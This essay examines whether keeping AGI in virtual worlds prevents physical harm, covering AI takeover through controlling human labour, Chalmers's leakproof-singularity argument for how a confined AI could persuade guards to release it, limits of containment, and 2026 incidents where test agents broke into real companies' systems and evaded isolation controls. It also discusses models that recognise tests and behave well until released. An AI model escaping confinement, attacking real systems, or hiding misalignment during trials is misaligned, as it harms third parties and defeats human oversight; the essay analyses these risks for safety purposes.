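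Even a large number of robots might be too unreliable to keep an industrial economy going. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that a factory with 99 percent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that many customers want 99.99 percent, which would cut the loss to about three minutes. The manufacturer Agility says it has reached this level in some specific applications, but not in general-purpose work. If robots had to maintain the power station that supplied their control computers, a long breakdown could stop all of them, and there would be no human engineers to restart the system.

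Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, calls a system that could do all this "self-sufficient AI". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that could maintain themselves and keep growing if a plague killed everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers this plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, expects it to take much longer.

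They may partly disagree about how much the AI would need to start with. It would not have to replace the billions of people who do physical work, because most of them grow food, build houses and care for others, which an AI doesn't need. A small stock of robots, solar panels and spare chips might be enough if it could repair and expand itself. But if the robots needed parts from thousands of specialized suppliers, they would break down long before they could rebuild the suppliers' factories.

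### Control, and disasters that people survive

An AI does not need to be self-sufficient to seize power. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and enslaved people can still run power stations. Dictators depend on their subjects for food, weapons and electricity, and this has not prevented dictatorship. An AI that needs human labour has a reason to control people, possibly a stronger one than an AI that doesn't.

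Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues, somewhat sarcastically, that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people because they are already building server farms, expanding power supplies and mining rare earths for AI. That is reassuring about extinction, but not about who would be in charge.

Human workers could also be much more productive under an AI's direction than under other people's. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, predicts that AI-directed human labour will greatly raise productivity before fully automated robot factories exist. An AI could guide ordinary workers through a job so that they did it almost as well as the best workers do today. This requires better thinking but not better robots. The essay is about economic growth, but an AI that had taken power could manage its subjects in the same way.

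Dependence leaves people with some power in that situation, since they could refuse to work. A strike by power station staff would threaten the AI's electricity supply. But the strikers would also cut off their own hospitals and water, and they would have to organize while the AI monitored their messages and rewarded people who stayed at work. Their leverage would last only until robots could do the same jobs.

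For this reason, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating extinction as a single act. It argues that an aggressor takes control by showing enough strength and disabling enough of the resistance, which requires far less than killing everyone. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. It could therefore rely on human labour while it built robots and meet RAND's fourth requirement later. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* similarly accepts that killing everyone would probably be suicide for an AI today, but expects this to change once AI-controlled systems can maintain the mines, factories and power grid.

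Dependence on human labour does the least to prevent disasters that most people survive. If an AI caused the deaths of a million people, more than eight billion would be left to make chips and electricity. An AI that cared only about its own supply chain would have no reason to avoid such a disaster unless it killed people that supply chain needed. Because so much knowledge is in the heads of particular engineers, the AI would have to spare those engineers, their suppliers and the people who kept them fed and healthy.

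RAND's team expected some people to survive a nuclear war, but the war would probably destroy much of the industry that the AI relied on, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to avoid one. Dependence on human labour thus gives some protection against disasters that would wreck the industrial economy, whether or not they would kill everyone, but almost none against a poisoned water supply or a local epidemic. According to The Sociable, RAND's report also found that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

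### Other companies' robots

A developer can reduce the direct harm its AGI does by giving it no robots, whatever other companies do. But the developer can't ensure on its own that the AGI will keep depending on people. If other companies' robots can run mines, chip factories and power stations, an AGI that gains control of those robots no longer needs human workers.

The restriction may not even reduce the number of robots. If the developer would have supplied a twentieth of the market, and its customers buy from its competitors instead, the total stays the same. Todd estimates that running a humanoid could eventually cost less than $1 an hour, so competitors would have a strong incentive to fill the gap. The companies that deploy the robots would mostly do so for ordinary commercial reasons, without considering what the robots might make possible for somebody else's AI.

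The AGI would still have to take over the robots, and their owners could protect them much as they protect industrial machines. Some of the robots might run on AIs that help to defend them. Karnofsky doubts that such a balance of power between AIs would help if they shared goals that people didn't and were willing to coordinate. If they did not coordinate, an AGI would face resistance from other machines as well as from people, and it could help to have many companies using different systems.

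Dependence on human labour is therefore a stronger reason for limits that apply to every company than for a rule that one developer adopts alone. These limits could cover the robots most useful for replacing people, such as those that repair power lines or make chips, and exempt robot vacuum cleaners. They would have to be international, because an AGI with internet access could use robots in a country that had not agreed to them.

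## Can the system be kept inside its virtual environment?

A virtual world prevents an AGI from doing harm through people and connected machines only while that world stays sealed. If the AGI gets out onto a network, it becomes a computer-only agent, and its operators may not know this has happened.

### Chalmers's leakproof ideal

Chalmers called the ideal a "leakproof singularity". By "singularity" he meant a rapid rise in intelligence that begins when AI systems design better AI systems. Developers would let this happen inside a virtual environment that nothing could leak out of, and would write the environment's laws so that no action inside it could open an exit. He called this second requirement "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that takes people out of a simulated world.

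He then explained why nobody can achieve the ideal:

1. A system that affects nobody outside is useless. At the very least, people have to observe it.
2. Observation lets information out, and the information affects the people who receive it.
3. Those people can presumably give the system more access, such as an internet connection or a robot body. They may want to, because many of the benefits they hope for depend on it.
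4. A system that can talk to them can try to persuade them. It might describe the diseases it would cure, or the people who will die this month without its help. A superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would succeed.
5. A system that can't talk to them but has read human texts could do the same through its behaviour, by acting in ways that lead observers to let it out.
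6. So it isn't enough to stop the system from getting out. Developers must also stop information about people from getting in.

The last requirement cannot be fully met, because people designed the virtual world and its design is evidence about them. Developers can remove quirks and hints, but a superintelligence might find some they missed. Even if it found none, it might plan an escape because designers could exist. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to leave will almost certainly succeed.

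The third step doesn't depend on any flaw in the software, because the simulation's owners may be able to release the AGI themselves. Chalmers pointed to role-playing games that Yudkowsky had run, in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. These games are poor evidence of how often a trained guard would give in, since nothing real was at stake. But some guards might have good reasons to release an AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safety measures, cite the case of someone close to death who releases a dangerous AGI because it offers a small chance of survival. This choice is rational if he cares mostly about his own life, and the AGI doesn't have to deceive him into making it.

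Developers could give the people who watch the system no power to release it, and require several other people to agree to any release. This would stop a single desperate guard from releasing the system, but it would not break Chalmers's chain, because the people deciding would still rely on what the watchers told them.

The sixth step is a more immediate problem for current AI. Large language models learn from human writing, so an AGI built from one would know a great deal about people before anyone put it in a virtual world. Chalmers seems to have had another kind of system in mind. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of a talk he gave that year, he compared direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution as routes to more intelligent systems, and said of evolution that it was "where my money is". Minds that evolved inside a simulation could,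 in principle, develop without reading any human text. An AGI built from a language model lacks that protection, and sealing its virtual world afterwards wouldn't remove what it had already learned.

In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers added that the danger of leakage is greatest when someone observes the simulation. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that if we live in a simulation, our creators will probably destroy us before we become a threat. Chalmers answered that superintelligent creators would probably run millions of simulations unattended and collect statistics at the end, and might find ways to make such simulations nearly harmless to themselves. A developer could copy this method. The statistics would still be an output, but an inhabitant of one simulation would have little ability to send a message through a few averages over a million runs. Those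 averages would also reveal little about whether a particular system is safe to release, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

### Why early systems may be easier to hold

Chalmers still thought that developers should build AI in virtual worlds, because the argument against confinement is strongest for a superintelligence. An early system might not be able to predict its observers well enough to manipulate them. He thought that if developers avoided red pills and communication, they could reasonably expect at least an initial period in which they could watch the system without giving it control over anything outside the virtual world.

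A virtual world can also delay the arrival of a superintelligence, because its operators can slow the computer that runs it, and its inhabitants can't think faster than that computer allows. If a system thinks 100 times as fast as a person, running it at a hundredth of its normal speed lets human observers keep up. Chalmers also described a design in which the simulated world has simple physics and the minds run as separate processes outside it. An inhabitant that examined its own head would find no brain there, so it would have trouble improving its own mind.

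An AGI that merely matches human ability falls within this early period, but guarding it is not trivial. Prisons mostly succeed in holding people who are about as clever as their guards, but some prisoners escape, usually because someone was careless or took a bribe. An AGI may also have advantages a prisoner lacks, such as many copies working together and a memory of everything it has read.

The difficulty of confinement also depends on how long it has to last. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had argued that nobody should ever release an AI from confinement. In his reply, Chalmers praised the rest of Yampolskiy's analysis but doubted this point. He expected that someone would eventually build an unconfined AI of more than human intelligence anyway, and thought it would be better if the first one was benign. On his view, confinement has to last only until developers know enough about the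 AI inside.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a rough consensus that external constraints may gain time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against superintelligent ones. They see confinement as a first line of defence and suggest developing cheap, ready-made software for it. A team that creates an AGI unexpectedly may not have done much work on security, and could use this software. But they also fear that it would make teams feel they had done their duty. Confinement is much less reliable when developers add it to a finished system than when they plan it from the start.

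### Worlds inside worlds

Developers could put one virtual world inside another, so that a system that escaped the first would still be inside the second and unable to affect anything real. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered such stacks of "sub-worlds" and concluded that the approach was not very promising.

At first sight, the arithmetic favours it. If each of three layers has a 10 percent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

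0.1³ = 0.1%

But the layers are unlikely to be independent, because they run on the same computer and the same people probably wrote them. If there is a 2 percent chance of a single flaw that opens every layer, the total chance of escape is about 2.1 percent with three layers and still about 2 percent with four. Extra layers also don't protect against a person who can open all of them.

The forum post *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* suggests where such flaws come from. It calls ideas such as the sealed box "only partially true" because they are simplified models of a messier physical world, and a model is exactly true only within itself. The laws of a simulated world may forbid any exit, and that holds inside the simulation. But every layer in the stack depends on a physical machine to carry out those laws, and the machine's chips, operating system and network cables can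 behave in ways the designers did not intend.

A second world might be more useful as an alarm. Armstrong and his co-authors also proposed "honey-pots", tempting resources that the system is forbidden to touch. A convincing outer world could work the same way, since a system that broke into it would show that it was willing to leave. This would catch careless systems better than patient ones, which may suspect a trap.

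### What computability theory rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical argument that total containment is impossible in principle. They define a containable machine as one with a control strategy that stops it when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test for harm, and they prove that no test can work for every program.

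The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Running the program can't always settle the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year may still stop later.

Now suppose that someone has a perfect harm test. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running them would harm people. Choose any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

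1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the second instruction only if T stops. Therefore

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.

For any T and I, we could then find out whether T halts on I by building HaltHarm and running the harm test on it. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm test exists.

The theorem is valid, but it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prove that confining a particular system is impossible. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that engineers formally verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling.

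Their definition also requires the guard to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious guard could block any program it can't show to be harmless. A guard that blocks every program would be safe and could be written in one line of code. A less strict guard would still block many harmless programs, and whether it would allow any useful ones is a practical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

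The proof also needs a program that can harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the first instruction in HaltHarm, which runs T, is harmless whatever T does, because the machine running it is isolated from the outside world. If the whole system were isolated, it couldn't carry out the second instruction, which is to harm people, and the correct answer to the harm test would always be "no". The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a sealed virtual world, and its proof assumes that a machine can be isolated.

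A system with very few outputs lies between these cases. If it can give only n yes-or-no answers, it can send 2ⁿ different messages, which is two for one answer, 1,024 for ten, and about a million for twenty. The operators of the one-answer system can check whether they would be safe after either answer without predicting which one the program will give, as long as the machine has no other outputs that they have overlooked. This is impractical for a system that writes essays, because there are too many possible essays to check. A false "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe could still kill a patient if the doctor believes it.

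Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and information about the state of the world. They may well be right, but this claim is about usefulness and isn't part of the theorem, and it leads back to Chalmers's first step. They also accept that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. People already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety.

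The result weakens Chalmers's plan to examine a system before releasing it. Without a general test, developers may have to rely on how the system behaved in the settings they tried. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. If confinement works only for early systems, operators may therefore have to guess when it no longer works.

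### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that models had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests. The tests used networks of ordinary computers rather than simulated bodies and landscapes, but the companies had meant to seal those networks off from the internet, as they would a virtual world.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In each, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. It actually had access because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

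| Model | What it reached | Whether it took the target for real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target, including login credentials and a database | Recognized in all four that the system was real; in two, reasoned that it must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen real systems that ran harmful software it had published, and more of one security company's infrastructure | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
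| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Took it for simulated during most of the run, then concluded that it was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet was real. It then reasoned away this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

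The companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal or deliberately trying to escape. That seems fair for the research model but more generous to Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognizing that the system was real. Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The newest model behaved best, but as Anthropic points out, three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend.

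These mistakes show a danger in virtual worlds that Chalmers did not discuss. Developers who train an AGI in a simulation teach it that nothing it does there hurts anyone, which is true only while the simulation is isolated from the real world. If the AGI then reaches a real machine and mistakes it for a simulated one, good values may not protect the people nearby, because it doesn't realize it could hurt anyone. The failure would be an accident, not an attempt to escape. Developers could reduce the risk by telling the system exactly which targets it may touch. Anthropic thinks clear limits of this kind might have prevented its own incidents.

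Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, reached an organization's systems. At that rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several such failures. But the estimate is shaky because four of the six runs came from the same badly named exercise.

The Claude incidents hardly tested whether a model can break out of a sealed environment, since the path to the internet was already open. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that several OpenAI models got around controls designed to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic, they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

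These models were also trying to complete a test. Fortune (2026) reports that they may not have regarded their actions as cheating, and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a belief that everything was simulated explains this case less well than it explains the Claude incidents. OpenAI describes the models' actions, which included communicating through unauthorized channels, as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's technical report, says the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

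Both companies could watch their systems, which was the main advantage Chalmers saw in a virtual world. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it found them only when it reviewed its records in July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the breach. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't cover when the behaviour began.

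No physical injuries were reported in any of these incidents. The models took credentials and data, and they weren't looking for equipment such as pumps or robots. Once a model has left its test network, whether it causes physical harm depends on what it is trying to do and how well other people protect their machines.

Chalmers's hope of containing early systems is still plausible after these cases, but only under stricter confinement. The models had learned from human text, and their evaluators had asked them to break into things. Chalmers would have recommended neither. A system learning to stack simulated boxes has much less reason to look for a way out. Still, the Hugging Face breach showed that a model doesn't have to be a superintelligence to defeat controls that a leading AI company thought adequate.

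### When someone else controls the system

The discussion so far has been about whether the system can escape its virtual environment. An attacker could also target the system from outside. How much the system's lack of a physical body limits him depends on how much of the system he controls.

An attacker who only manipulates the system, for example by planting misleading text where the system will read it, can misuse only what the system already has, so the restriction on direct harm works as intended. If the virtual world is sealed, the attacker first has to get the text inside.

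An attacker who gains unauthorized access to the system can do more. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to a small group, through a supplier's environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes this as unauthorized access to the tool, which is different from stealing the model. An intruder with this kind of access could improvise a physical body for the system by sending it pictures from a robot's camera and passing its replies to the robot's controls. The developer could at least stop this by closing the account.

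Stealing the weights removes even that protection. The weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The virtual body is separate software that connects the model to a simulated world or an office computer, so a thief can leave it behind and connect the model to a robot, a car or a factory. In the earlier model, the share of deliberate direct harm that reroutes is then close to 1 for any thief who owns a robot. The same is true of anyone with a robot if the developer publishes the weights.

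A stolen model that learned to move only in simulation may control a real robot badly at first, because simulations differ from the real world, a problem known as the reality gap. This obstacle is shrinking for general models. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, programmed a robot dog within minutes. A developer could also train the model to refuse to operate physical machines. Unlike the virtual body, this training would remain in the stolen weights, but a thief can train the model further and may be able to remove the refusal.

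Isolation offers some protection against theft, because a model's weights are a large file that takes a long time to copy over a slow connection. A thief could copy a trillion one-byte weights in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. If the sealed world's only link, for its operators' reports, carries one megabit per second, copying takes about three months, and somebody should notice. The slow link would also delay a misaligned system that tried to copy itself out. Anthropic says none of its models tried this in the three incidents. A slow link would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive.

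## Is a virtual body a permanent limit or a stage before a physical one?

Developers could permanently withhold a physical body from an AGI, or they could keep it in a simulation for a trial period and give it a body if it behaves well. A permanent limit prevents direct physical harm whatever the system's goals are. After a trial, people's safety depends on whether the system's behavior in the simulation accurately predicted how it would behave in a physical body.

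### Chalmers's stages

Chalmers proposed a trial. His plan runs roughly like this:

1. Developers create the system in a virtual world and watch how it behaves in many environments.
2. If it has undesirable properties, they leave it in isolation.
3. If it looks helpful, they allow it limited communication with people.
4. Later, they connect it to bodies in the real world and give it access to its own code.

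He thought developers might not be able to switch off a failed world, because this would be "a form of genocide" if its inhabitants were conscious. They could instead slow the computer down while they worked on other systems in other worlds.

The order of the steps is debatable. An AGI that can converse can cause harm through the people it talks to, and if it is capable, that may be a larger danger than a body. A developer could reasonably let the system control a slow, weak robot in an empty room with no network connection before letting it write to strangers. The last step also combines two kinds of access that could be granted separately. If the system rewrites its own code after passing the trial, it is no longer the system the developers tested.

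The value of a pass depends on how often dangerous systems pass too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system in ten would be dangerous in a physical body, and that the trial passes 95 percent of the safe systems and 30 percent of the dangerous ones. Among the systems that pass, the dangerous share is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

The trial has cut the risk by about two-thirds. But if dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, the share of dangerous systems among those that pass stays at 10 percent, and the developers have learned nothing. That could happen because the simulation leaves out whatever makes the system dangerous in reality, or because the system recognizes the trial and behaves differently during it.

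### From simulated rooms to real ones

Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI safety lists the gap between simulation and reality as an open challenge. Simulators don't adequately reproduce physics, human behaviour or long interactions, so safety shown in simulation often fails to carry over to the real world. A simulated floor may have the wrong friction. A simulated grandfather won't grab the robot's arm to steady himself unless a programmer thought of it. A ten-minute test can't show how a robot behaves at the end of a long day in a house where people have moved the furniture.

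*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that several systems for following directions through a building performed substantially worse on a physical robot in ten real scenes than in simulation. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes 31 exploratory runs in which an agent controlled a four-legged robot at two indoor sites. The agent often reasoned well over short stretches and identified the right objects. Most of its failures involved awareness of its own body, movements it did not verify, and keeping track of places from one view to the next.

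However, *ENACT* (2025) tested whether AI models that handle both pictures and text understand how a scene changes as someone moves things around in it. It found no significant gap between their scores on questions made in a simulator and on 960 similar questions made from real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace. But the models only answered questions and did not control a robot arm.

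These results are consistent if understanding a scene transfers better from simulation to the physical world than moving through it does. A system that learned in simulation that a pan is hot will probably retain that knowledge in a real kitchen, but it may misjudge where its elbow is. The knowledge may also not be enough to keep it safe. Alt and colleagues point out that models that can identify a risk in the abstract sometimes fail to act safely in a concrete situation.

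Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem. If a robot completes three million simulated tasks without injuring anyone, its developers can be about 95 percent confident that its injury rate in that simulation is below one in a million. Suppose that one real task in 1,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, and that the robot injures somebody in a tenth of those cases. Its real injury rate is one in 10,000, or 100 times the limit the developers thought they had established.

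Developers can look for such omissions by testing the robot in real rooms, but Alt and colleagues note that this is slow and expensive, and that many dangerous situations would be unethical to stage. For example, developers can't let a robot drop real patients to measure how often it happens. Simulation is therefore most needed for rare, dangerous cases, where its accuracy is also hardest to check.

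### Tests that the system recognizes

A well-meaning system will make most of its mistakes whether or not it knows it is on trial, but a misaligned system that knows has a reason to behave well until the trial ends.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who did not write the survey, measured in *EvalDetectBench* how well language models can tell a test from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and of sessions in which a model used tools, mostly for coding. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a practical task done or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that classed it as a test.

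The researchers summarized each model's results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

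These figures are best read as an upper limit, because the researchers asked the models outright. A model that can identify a test when asked might never consider the question unprompted, or might not act on the answer. The researchers also could not rule out dishonest answers. The figures come from chats and coding sessions, which are very different from a simulated kitchen.

The models also often mistook real use for a test. In one part of *EvalDetectBench*, six models judged real sessions and classed them as tests in 41 to 60 percent of their answers, depending on which company's model had done the work in them. If a system controlling a robot made this error, it might take risks with a real child it believed was simulated, much as Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after deciding that they were simulated.

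*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed findings on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found that strengthening or weakening models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

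Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned this in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, but a model can notice without saying so. The paper also cites an OpenAI result in which training against covert behaviour reduced that behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing tests. A trial in a virtual world could mislead in the same way if developers kept retraining a system until it passed.

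Alt and colleagues predict that robot models will also become good at recognizing tests, because simulated training worlds may "look and feel" simulated. They have not measured this, but it is part of why they plan to work with real robots from the start.

Some AI researchers hope to exploit the system's uncertainty instead. They would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could not be sure that the real world was not yet another simulation. It might then decide not to seize power, in case its actual creators were still watching. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would work out where it was:

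- The real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs. The laws of a game like Minecraft could not have produced it.
- The real world responds intelligently. If a superintelligence made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades of human quality might follow within a day. Operators could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but not those.
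- The laws of physics are simple and apply to the AI itself, whereas a simulated world looks like a video game with an AI attached.

They add that even if the AI suspected that our universe was also a simulation, it would have no particular reason to think that whoever ran it wanted people treated well.

These arguments explain how an AI could tell that it had been released. They are weaker evidence that it would recognize a simulation from inside, since an AI that has never seen anything else might take a small world for the whole of reality. But Chalmers's less demanding design, in which an inhabitant finds no brain in its own head, would produce the mismatch that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Developers could remove this clue only by simulating a world detailed enough to contain the AI's own machinery, which would take enormous resources.

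A misaligned AI can also behave well whenever it is unsure whether it is in a simulation, and wait until it is confident that it has been released. This requires patience and a goal that can wait, which an early system might not have. Chalmers's trial is therefore more informative about impulsive systems than about patient ones.

### Agents in games and robots in factories

Google DeepMind works on both simulated and physical bodies. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games through much the same interface as a person. It sees the screen, sends keyboard and mouse commands, and can talk to the user about what it is doing. It is based on Gemini, Google's general AI model, and was trained mostly on recordings of people playing games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*.

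Without this extra training, two Gemini models completed only 3.2 and 7.0 percent of the tasks, so general knowledge alone was not enough for them to act well in a 3D world. SIMA 2 came close to human performance in many of the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

SIMA 2 can also practise in worlds generated by Genie 3, an AI system that turns a description into a realistic scene the agent can move through. In one experiment, a Gemini model scored SIMA 2's attempts at tasks in generated city scenes, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. It then did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor in October with advanced physics and natural human motion. Better physics could narrow the gap with reality. Natural motion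 helps less with the problem of simulated people, because they can move convincingly and still never do the foolish things that real people do.

SIMA Team hopes that these skills will eventually transfer to robots, and suggests that an agent might control one by keyboard and mouse. The evidence so far comes from games, research environments and generated scenes, and it is little help in judging whether such an agent would be safe in a physical body. Combat is one of the eight main skills on which SIMA Team evaluated the agent, and doing well in *Valheim* includes hunting deer. A developer who wanted to use a virtual world as a safety trial would have to design it to test whether the agent harms people, and few commercial games are designed for that.

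SIMA 2 also isn't isolated in the way Chalmers recommended, because it talks to its users and is based on a model trained on human text.

Google DeepMind has also put other versions of Gemini into robots. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a system for whole-body control, fine handwork and teamwork. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that the company trained the system for each task in its demonstration video using human remote control, video examples and simulations. The company's stated goal is "physical AGI", meaning a robot that can do anything a person can.

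In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced the next version of Google DeepMind's AI for robots in November. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, a general model called Gemini 4 Argon used real camera data to build thousands of simulations for training the new version. Humanoid robots running it assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe with a 96 percent success rate. Google DeepMind uses simulation to teach robots rather than to confine a model until it qualifies for a physical body.

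The company tests for safety before wider release. Engadget reports that each model in Gemini Robotics 2 has its own guardrails, and that a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic checks whether the system can detect that a command will lead to harm. For version 2.5, the company published 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. According to UA.News, the company reports a 98.8 percent safety rate with Argon in the system, compared with 73.5 percent for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but if the newer figure covers all 1,500 prompts, about 18 of them still worked, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that works.

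*EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticizes existing robot benchmarks, including earlier ones in the ASIMOV series, for concentrating on narrow judgements such as whether to accept or refuse a command. In a real emergency, a robot may have to decide whether to recover by itself or hand control to a person, and *EmbodiSafety* also tests that choice.

Tricky prompts test whether attackers can manipulate the robot. Factory trials measure how often it makes mistakes, although a 96 percent success rate doesn't show whether the failures were dangerous. Neither test is well suited to finding a misaligned system that behaves well because it knows people are watching. This weakness may matter little for current robots, but detecting such a system is one of the main things an AGI trial would have to do.

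### What a permanent limit would cost

Alt and colleagues hope that intelligent machines will take over dangerous and monotonous jobs, make housing, medicine and food much cheaper, and give elderly and disabled people more independence. Perlo and colleagues add that robots could fill farming and manufacturing jobs as working-age populations decline.

If AGI were permanently banned from having a body, simpler robots could still do much of this work. The loss would be greatest where the surroundings are hard to predict. A rescue robot finds different rubble in every collapsed house, and a robot carer may have to lift someone out of bed, find the right pills and notice that the gas is on. An AGI without a body could talk a human carer through these jobs, but this would not help where there are too few carers.

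A trial gives up these benefits only until it ends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI-controlled robots would save 100 lives a year and take 10. A permanent ban would then mean 90 more deaths every year, while a five-year trial would mean 450 in total. The trial would still be justified if, for example, it had a 5 percent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 10,000 people, since that would save 500 lives on average. Such a fault is conceivable if thousands of robots run the same model. A permanent ban would be justified only if no trial of acceptable length could reveal the danger.

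Rich simulations are also expensive. Generated worlds such as Genie's may reduce the cost, because they produce what the agent sees without simulating every atom behind it. But a scene can look right and still misrepresent how much weight a shelf will bear. Developers have to spend more on accuracy if they want the results to apply to a physical body, and more still on detail if they want to hide that the world is simulated. A permanent virtual body would not have to imitate reality so closely, since nobody would use it to predict how the system would behave in a physical one.

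Competitors may not accept either restriction. Chalmers acknowledged that financial, intellectual or military competition could lead developers to ignore such limits, and mostly set the practical question aside. Alt and colleagues also expect international competition to push companies and governments to deploy unsafe physical AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. A temporary limit is probably easier to agree on, because developers could expect a product in the end. But each extra year of testing would give a less careful competitor another year of sales, so developers would feel pressure to shorten the trial.

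### Rules for robots

Google DeepMind does not reserve its general models for virtual bodies. Its *Gemini Robotics* product page advertises an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". According to UA.News, the company has supplied version 2.5 to partners including Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, but not to the public.

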